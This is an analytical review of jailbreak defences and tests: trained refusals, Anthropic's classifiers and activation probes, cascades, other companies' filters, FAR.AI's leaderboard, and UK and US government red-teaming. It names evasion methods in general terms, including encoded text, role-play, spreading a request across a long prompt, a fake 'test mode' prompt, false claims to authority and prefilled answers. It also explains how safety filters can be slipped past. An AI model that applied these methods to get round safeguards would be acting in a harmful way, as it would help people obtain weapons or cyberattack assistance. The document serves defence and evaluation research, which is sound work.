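It is sensible to measure how much compute an attack needs, but these amounts are tiny. A single modern AI chip can do 45 trillion operations in about a second, so even a hundredfold increase would hardly hinder an attacker. The large budgets in the earlier study weren't always necessary either. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search typically found its first success after 13 queries when there was no defence, and after 14 to 46 queries when there was one, depending on which of seven defences was used. If the developer is monitoring the account, the number of queries may matter more than the compute they use.

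### Newer training and combinations

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) report the most encouraging results for a trained defence in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They pair each plain harmful request with a jailbreak that disguises it, then train the model so that its activations just before it starts to reason are the same for both. If the model would refuse the plain request, it should then refuse the disguised one too. Training used only about 100 pairs for each model, plus 100 harmless prompts. For comparison, they also trained models to give the same answer to both prompts, without matching the activations.

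They tested both methods with fixed jailbreaks and with an attacker model that they trained separately against each defended model. The attacker had 40 attempts at each request.

| Model | Static: matched activations | Static: matched answers | Adaptive: no defence | Adaptive: matched activations | Adaptive: matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.5% | 0% | 94% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 18.4% | 100% | 0% | 30% |
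| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.4% | 51.0% | 100% | 14% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.2% | 14.3% | 88% | 33% | 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.0% | 0% | 97% | 0% | 15% |

The results for Phi-4-reasoning also show that static tests can mislead. Matching the answers and matching the activations both looked almost perfect against fixed jailbreaks, with matching the answers very slightly ahead, but matching the activations was clearly better against the adaptive attacker.

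Matching the activations also seems to make the refusal independent of the model's reasoning. The researchers replaced that reasoning with an undefended model's reasoning in favour of complying, and the defended models still refused at least 98% of the time. Models trained to match answers often followed the substituted reasoning. The activation-matched models' refusals are a considerable improvement on the shallow refusals described earlier, which fail once the answer has begun by agreeing.

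The method reduced MMLU scores by about 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points or less for matching answers. That is a large loss for a commercial model. The attacker was also weaker than the one that defeated circuit breakers. It was a small model that made a quarter as many attempts, and it learned from the same style of jailbreak used to train the defence. Shah and colleagues didn't test attacks that use the model's internals, and they warn that other untested attacks may work. Their method held up much less well against prompt injection, where adaptive attacks succeeded 37% to 96% of the time.

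Developers can combine defences. Luo and Han tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that none was best in every situation, but well-chosen combinations improved safety a lot with little loss of usefulness. A company can add these defences, such as changes to the prompt and filters on prompts and answers, without retraining the model. Mia and colleagues recommend judging any such addition by how much it improves on the model's own refusals and how much it reduces speed and usefulness.

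Nasr and colleagues doubt that stacking more filters solves the problem, and report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. They also paired MetaSecAlign with each of seven other defences, and their search succeeded in 64% to 99% of scenarios, depending on the pair. Those experiments tested prompt injection, so they don't directly contradict Luo and Han's more hopeful results for jailbreaks. But Luo and Han considered only single-turn attacks, and chose ones that worked well on undefended models. An attacker who had studied a particular combination of defences might do much better against it.

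## Do filters around the model stop jailbreaks?

Filters stop most jailbreaks, but not all. The best filters have made universal jailbreaks for questions about weapons rare and slow to find, and they now add fairly little computation and cause fairly few false refusals. The four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested did much worse, but they were designed to stop prompt injection.

A filter has some advantages over refusal training. It has a single task, so it avoids competing objectives, and it can check the answer as well as the prompt. However someone words a request for help with a nerve agent, the answer is only useful if it contains that help, and a filter on the answer may recognise it. Attackers can make the model disguise its answer, but this often makes the answer less accurate (the jailbreak tax).

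### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The filters with the most public evidence behind them come from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained them from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list of permitted topics is essential because without it the filters would have little basis for separating dangerous chemistry from harmless chemistry.

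A language model without refusal training then writes prompts on every topic in the constitution, harmful and harmless, and answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. To prepare the filters for disguised requests, the researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new jailbreaks, including long and multi-turn ones, and they add ordinary harmless prompts and answers from contractors. When a new threat appears, the researchers can change the constitution's rules and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

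The researchers use this data to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt, and the output classifier reads only the answer. The input classifier also blocks prompts that try to set up a code for the answer, because the output classifier couldn't decode the answer without the prompt.

The output classifier updates a score after every token, estimating how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Users can therefore read the answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end. Early in training, each token's score counts separately, which keeps training stable. The emphasis then moves gradually to the highest score so far, because in use a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

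### Results in 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested more than one version of the system, and the best-known results don't all belong to the same one.

The first version was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of their test questions. An answer counted if it had at least half as much detail as one from an unprotected model. About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours. Because the 90% interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, Anthropic usually says "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five.

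This result was strong, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it could not have been sold. Some of the best reports also scored well more because of how answers were graded than because the filters failed. Testers reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or got answers that earned points by being very long. One apparent universal jailbreak was caused by a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

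The researchers also ran a sample of the testers' prompts on systems with different protections. A model without any safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. This is low for an unprotected model, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of so many questions. Refusal training reduced the figure only to about 14%. It fell to 2% when the input classifier was added, and to 0.5% with both classifiers.

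A later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public summary of the work, reports that this version reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4% and needed 23.7% more computing than the model alone. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method for all four kinds of weapon, the system refused about 1.74% of real traffic, so broader coverage seems to cause noticeably more false refusals.

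The 10,000 prompts were a static test, and people who could adapt their attacks did better. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a version of the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another's method a borderline case of one. The most successful methods included encoded text, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones.

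Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Participants had an advantage over real attackers, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. The winning answers also generally contained less detail than an unprotected model's, although participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. Still, 50 hours isn't very long for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

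### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further tests revealed. An attacker could spread a harmful request over a long prompt in harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them together. Or they could have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Both methods worked because separate filters checked the prompt and the answer, and neither filter could connect the two.

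Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with an exchange classifier. It first reads the prompt alone, then reads the answer a few tokens at a time, together with the prompt. In tests with eight questions about weapons, four attacks on the older design got the model to answer every question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers reported that these attacks took 27 hours on average to find. They found only one such attack on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. But a fairly large model now had to read every answer, so the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old filters.

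A cascade reduces this cost. A cheap classifier screens every exchange, and a more expensive one reads only the exchanges that the first one flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to passing a case to a manager. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because they lead to a second check and not to a refusal. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, this stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The cost was therefore roughly

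1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

of the cost of using the second stage on everything. With the help of newer models and better software, the whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier.

In a cascade, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so the cascade misses any attack that the first stage misses. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

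### Activation probes

An activation probe makes an even cheaper first stage, because the protected model computes its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues' probe gives each token t a score

z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

and turns the score into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here ψ(t) is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, W is a list of learned numbers of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its number in W and adds up the results. In effect, it measures how far the activations extend along one learned direction, which is similar to the refusal direction described earlier. A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a higher score gives a higher probability.

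To show how little computing a probe needs, Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 27 billion weights. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, or 188,416 numbers per token. A probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Gemma itself needs about 54 billion, so the separate filter would add about 15% to the computing, while the probe would add less than a thousandth of 1%.

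The simple formula has two problems when the probe has to score an answer as the model writes it. One is that a single odd token can get a very high score. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the scores of the last M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

The probe scores each token for harm, and averaging the scores over M = 16 tokens worked best. Suppose 15 tokens in a harmless answer score −4 and one scores 8. Without averaging, the token that scores 8 has a harm probability above 99.9%, and the filter would stop the answer. The average of the 16 scores is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 4%. Harmful text should raise the scores of many tokens in a row, so its average should still be high. In deployment, the probe instead uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

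The other problem is that each training label applies to a whole exchange, even if the harm begins near the end. Imagine two conversations that open with the same question about fertiliser, only one of which later turns to explosives. If every token counted equally, training would push the opening towards "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other. The probe would settle at about 50% for an ordinary gardening question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted loss:

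L = Σ w(t) × ℓ(t), where w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z̄(s)/τ)

The loss at one token, ℓ(t), is −log p(t) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p(t)) if it is harmless, with p(t) now computed from the smoothed score. The sum in the weight runs over all the tokens s in the exchange. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The researchers set it to 1, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the innocent opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives the harmful part a high one. In a harmless exchange, the tokens with the highest scores dominate the loss, so training mainly lowers the scores of the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm.

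The researchers tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. Using both smoothing and weighting gave the lowest attack success rate, and using neither gave the highest. The probe alone did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it wrongly flagged more harmless science questions. Combining the probe with that classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two ordinary classifiers. The probe's scores were less strongly correlated with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores were with each other, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. The tests were static. The researchers also used the same exchanges to choose how much weight to give each classifier, which may slightly overstate how well the combination works.

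The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. It then combines the two scores:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Anthropic argues that a probe is harder to get past than a text filter, because a prompt can't easily control a model's internal activations. That is plausible, but the jailbreak string that Arditi and colleagues studied worked partly by reducing the model's activations along the refusal direction.

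Probes have weaknesses too. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that dangerous content in the middle of harmless text could confuse them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on the internal workings of one version of a model. Developers often compress or fine-tune a model after release, and a probe trained on the original may no longer work properly.

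### How certain is the improvement?

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting the "high-risk vulnerabilities" in each. An attack counted as one if it got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The table adds a 95% range for each rate.

| System | Serious flaws | Test queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries (95% range) | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
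|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system's rate is almost four times lower than the oldest's, but it comes from a single flaw. The Poisson distribution shows how much such a small count could owe to luck. If testers would find λ flaws on average, the chance that they find exactly k is

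λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

The 95% range for the newest system's true average is 0.025 to 5.57 flaws in 198,000 queries, or 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. If the true average were 5.57, testers would still find one flaw or none 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.025, they would find at least one 2.5% of the time. Most of the oldest system's range lies inside the newest system's range.

The two systems could still differ even though their ranges overlap, so it helps to compare them directly. Testers found 14 flaws, and the newest system received 22% of the queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, about three of the 14 flaws would be in the newest one on average. The chance of it having one or none would be about 15%, which is too high to rule out luck.

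The three newer systems all read the answer along with the prompt, and grouping them makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Together they had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design. If there were no real difference, a result at least this favourable would occur less than 5% of the time. So there is some evidence that exchange classifiers are harder to break than the old design, but very little evidence that the newest system is harder to break than the other two.

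Even these calculations are probably too generous, because they assume that flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, when one good tester may find several. The tests also changed between rounds. Anthropic raised the top prize, and for the last two systems it replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with grading criteria. The protected model wasn't always the same either. The saving in computing is much more certain than the gain in security. Anthropic estimates that the newest system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

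### What a flag means

For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the newest system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without affecting what users received. The system flagged 0.05% of them. Of 10 million exchanges, the probe would send about 550,000 to the second stage, and the system would flag 5,000.

Most of those flags are false alarms if attacks are rare. If one exchange in 100,000 is an attack and the system catches 95% of them, only 95 of the 5,000 flags are correct, or about 2%. For half the flags to be correct, the system would have to catch 2,500 attacks, or one in every 4,000 exchanges. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a user means harm. Blocking the answer makes sense, but a developer would need more evidence before closing the account.

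The newest classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% that the first-generation design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, using the first generation's original figure of 0.38%, but that figure came from a different version of the system and a small sample. The two systems in between both refused less traffic than the newest one.

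An average over all users also hides large differences between them. Most people never ask about pathogens, so a filter for biological weapons will rarely affect them, but a biologist may run into it every day. In Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks raised its false-alarm rate on a set of difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

### What the filters don't cover

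All of these results concern a set of questions that Anthropic deliberately kept narrow. Its filters concentrate on weapons projects in which an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company admits that they protect less well against someone who needs only a little help, or who tries to build a weapon in a way the company hasn't focused on. Even within biology, the classifiers it tested before release in 2025 blocked only 72.3% of the questions in a test of practical virology, because many of the questions were outside the classifiers' intended scope.

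Filtering only a narrow range of material keeps false refusals down, and Anthropic thinks it also gives people less reason to look for jailbreaks. Customers with a legitimate need for the blocked material can apply for an exemption. An attacker could then get around the filters by stealing an exempt customer's access key, which Anthropic tries to prevent by checking these customers' security and monitoring how they use the model.

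Some attackers also get past the filters within the area they cover. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers from outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

### Filters at other companies

Other developers have also settled on probes and cascades, but they have published more about computer security than about weapons. Security is harder to filter because a request to attack a system can look almost the same as a request to test its defences.

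*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini from the prompt alone. The researchers' main problem was handling long prompts. Training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so they wanted to train only on short prompts, but simpler probes trained this way failed on long ones.

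| Method | Long attack prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over a very long prompt hides a short harmful passage. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but any one of a million tokens can then cause a false alarm. The method in the third row did well on both measures because it combined short windows with learned weights for the more important tokens. The method in the second row resembles the moving average in Anthropic's probe, but Google's version lacked Anthropic's weighted training, so we can't infer Anthropic's false alarm rate from Google's.

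Google's cascade also differs from Anthropic's. It lets through prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was large.

The probes did worse on harmful requests that were deliberately disguised. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42% of those that another model had rewritten as part of a story, while Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed probes based on this work, which makes sense if most attackers don't adapt.

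OpenAI has used two-stage filters for some time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage in its earlier systems checked only whether a conversation was about a sensitive topic, such as biology. Anthropic's first stage looks for harm directly, so it should send fewer ordinary questions about these topics to the second stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company introduced activation probes with GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more effort into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security.

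Reflection AI built a probe for its Beam model that handles long sessions differently from Anthropic's. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, each containing a single request, action or explanation. The probe therefore learns directly from the labels which part is harmful, whereas Anthropic labels whole exchanges and relies on the weighted loss to locate the harmful part. The probe also updates a simple memory with every token, so its score depends on earlier messages as well as the current one.

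With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces, and Kimi K3, which read the text, detected 72.7%. With a 1% limit, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of long sessions, while Kimi K3 had no special training for the task. On single requests about computer security, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

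The 5% setting was based on deliberately difficult validation sessions, and that rate would be far too high across all users. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe flagged 0.56%, which would still mean 56,000 interruptions in 10 million sessions. The 0.56% rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because a coding session can contain many exchanges.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks that Gray Swan's automated attacker had found against Beam. Counting flagged attacks as blocked reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. At least one attack still worked for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, down from 77. But the attacker had developed these attacks without the probe in place, so this was another static test.

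## How do released systems do when outsiders test them?

Results vary widely between systems. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tried the same 1,500 jailbreaks on the leading models of four companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none for the other two. But these attacks were static, and government testers who could adapt theirs have done better. By December 2025, British testers had found weaknesses in every system they had examined, though this took minutes with some and hours with others. In 2026, American investigators got plans for attacks from all four chatbots they tested.

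### How FAR.AI's leaderboard works

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The researchers started with 67 techniques, taken mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves. The rest add something, such as a character for the model to play, an encoding or a scripted second message. Companies tend to block prompts that have circulated widely, so the researchers kept the idea behind each technique and usually wrote a new version.

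There are more than 100 million valid ways to combine these techniques. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together without tailoring them to any particular model.

They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests ask for technical information with little legitimate use, so an attacker can't make them innocent by giving a good reason. The other half are less technical but plainly harmful. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and sometimes disagreed about chemistry and explosives, because the same information can have industrial or educational uses.

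The four models rarely answered these requests without a jailbreak, so a test with only direct requests would have made them all look safe. When the researchers made each request ten times, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

The researchers tested combinations in three stages because running every one on every request would have been too expensive. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. The researchers ran those that passed on all 72 requests and counted them as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least 54 (75%). The short first stage probably rejects few good jailbreaks, since one that works 75% of the time would pass it about 97% of the time.

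| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's experience made a big difference. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert and random search mostly succeeded on the same models and domains. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer could therefore use inexpensive random tests to find out which domains an expert would break most easily.

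Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro weren't weak in every test. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. The expert also found none for biology on Grok 4.5, after finding ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the results by describing $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain.

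### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 average is the amount the researchers spent on random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks they found, which implies a total of about $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they found 18 at an average of $278 each, or about $5,000 in total.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first. Their imaginary attacker tries combinations in random order, drops the weak ones after eight requests and checks each promising one on about 100. The cost is roughly

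price of one attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

with an adjustment for combinations that are really variations on one idea. If all the successful ones are near-duplicates, an attacker has fewer separate chances of stumbling on something that works. This method gives $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out biology.

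When a search finds no combination that works, the researchers can't calculate the average number an attacker would have to try, but they can set a lower bound. If a share p of all combinations work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.3% and smaller when p is higher. So after 1,000 failures, they can be 95% confident that fewer than three combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. If testing each combination thoroughly cost $42, for example, the average attacker would spend at least about $14,000.

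This is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, someone who tried only 100 would have a 26% chance of finding one. The bound also depends largely on how many combinations the researchers tried. It is $14,200 for every domain on both stronger models and for biology on the two weaker ones, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

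FAR.AI describes the gap between the weakest and strongest models as more than a hundredfold, but this compares an average ($58) with a bound ($14,000). Based on the estimates for a single attacker, the bound is 69 to 139 times the cost for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and 24 to 46 times that for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are still large, but the dollar amounts assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and even $14,000 wouldn't deter a well-funded group.

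### Checking the graders

Three automated graders, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a list made for that request. To check the graders, members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders counted 2.3% of the real failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

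These errors make jailbreaks look weaker than they are. Solving the earlier formula for a grader's mistakes gives the true success rate:

(m − f) / (t − f)

Here m is the measured rate, t is the share of real successes that the graders count as successes, and f is the share of real failures that they count as successes.

Suppose the graders give a jailbreak a success rate of 60%. They recognise 76.4% of real successes and wrongly count 2.3% of failures as successes, so the true rate would be (60 − 2.3) / (76.4 − 2.3), or about 78%. The leaderboard would have left this jailbreak out even though its true rate was above the 75% threshold.

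That correction may well be too large, because the sample of 600 was stratified. The researchers chose 400 of the answers, from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to include similar numbers that the graders had called successes and failures. The share of real successes that the graders missed depends on this mix, because a sample with more answers that the graders called failures would also have contained more of their misses.

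How often each verdict was right doesn't depend on the mix in the same way. In those 400 answers, about 97% of the ones the graders called successes really were successes, and so were about 28% of the ones they called failures. With these figures, a measured rate of 60% corresponds to

0.6 × 97% + 0.4 × 28% ≈ 69%

This calculation puts the jailbreak below the threshold after all. Both methods suggest that the graders undercount successes, but the two methods give different estimates of how much.

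The other 200 answers were a random sample from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and none was a real success. This fits the zeros for the newer Claude and GPT models, but it also means the check couldn't measure how often the graders miss a real success on those companies' models.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

The biggest omission is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues excluded because running them for all their combinations and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. So the omission matters most for the two models with a score of zero. The methods they left out include Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search that got nearly all of a set of harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers.

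The tests also didn't cover agents. Each test was a request sent through an API, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the graders looked only at the text that came back. The results therefore don't show whether a model with access to tools would carry out a cyberattack.

All 360 requests were harmful, so the leaderboard doesn't count false refusals, and a system that blocks too much has an advantage. The service for Claude Fable 5 blocked every plain request before the model wrote anything, but Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones. The graders also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. Timm and colleagues think this omission matters little for the comparison because the jailbreak tax is small for capable models and the difference in the number of jailbreaks is so large.

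FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets usable help with the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but a model that fails it has weaknesses that other companies already know how to fix. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It would be a sensible minimum, though a buyer would also want to know how well the system resists adaptive attacks and how much harmless work it blocks.

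### Attackers who can adapt

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has been testing advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes research on more than 30 systems and reports weaknesses in the safeguards of every system tested. The effort needed to jailbreak them varied a lot, however. For some kinds of harmful request, two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 in how much effort experts needed.

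The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports how long it took to find a universal jailbreak, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours. Seven hours is less than a day's work for an expert, so it wouldn't stop a determined attacker with the same skills, but it would probably stop many less skilled people. It also gives the company more time to notice the attacker's account.

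The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the four most used chatbots, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, in spring 2026 and made the results public that November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how investigators got plans for attacks from all four using ordinary prompts and common jailbreaking techniques. Each service produced plans in less than 12 hours. Two gave plans for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave plans for physical attacks on the electrical grid.

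All four services resisted at some point, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around this every time. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them good enough to carry out.

Adaptive attacks also worked better than static ones in this investigation. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the investigation, explains that GAO began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four services. The investigators, who posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI, succeeded when they improvised follow-up messages based on each chatbot's answers.

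OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and concluded that only three fell short of its current policies. This doesn't necessarily conflict with GAO's result. A user can assemble a plan over a long conversation in which nearly every answer is acceptable by itself, so grading the answers one at a time may miss it. The company and the investigators may instead disagree about what counts as harmful help.

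GAO's tests show that each service could fail, but not how often. The investigators tried only one scenario on each service, and GAO didn't publish which service produced which plan, so nobody can use the results to rank the companies. Some plans also had mistakes, and Brinsa mentions one that proposed a convention centre on a day when nothing was happening there. The investigators couldn't check every step, for reasons of safety and time.

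It is also unclear how much the chatbots added. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says that the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months. For a bombing or an attack on the grid, much of the danger may come from that saving in time and effort. Developers worry most about requests involving biological weapons, which depend more on scarce expertise.

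Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's tests in the spring, but models from the same companies did very well in FAR.AI's tests a few months later. The companies had changed their models and safeguards in the meantime, which may explain some of the difference. The tests also measured different things. GAO needed one usable plan and could adapt its questions until it got one, while FAR.AI looked for a fixed method that worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. FAR.AI also didn't cover physical attacks on the grid. A system that is very hard to break with one reusable prompt can still fail in a long conversation about a subject that its strongest filters don't cover.

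### What separates strong systems from weak ones

In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). The model refused every direct request, but the three jailbreaks they then tried worked on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain.

| Type of jailbreak | Attacker's effort | Success rate |
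|---|---|---|
| A public prompt that pretends to put the model in a test mode | 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim to special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| The start of the answer written by the attacker | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Someone had posted the first jailbreak on social media for use on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model, so DeepSeek had evidently not fixed the weakness. The third exploits shallow safety training, which researchers had described two years earlier. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. Struppek and colleagues ran the test on DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have put filters around the model. Any filters it did use failed.

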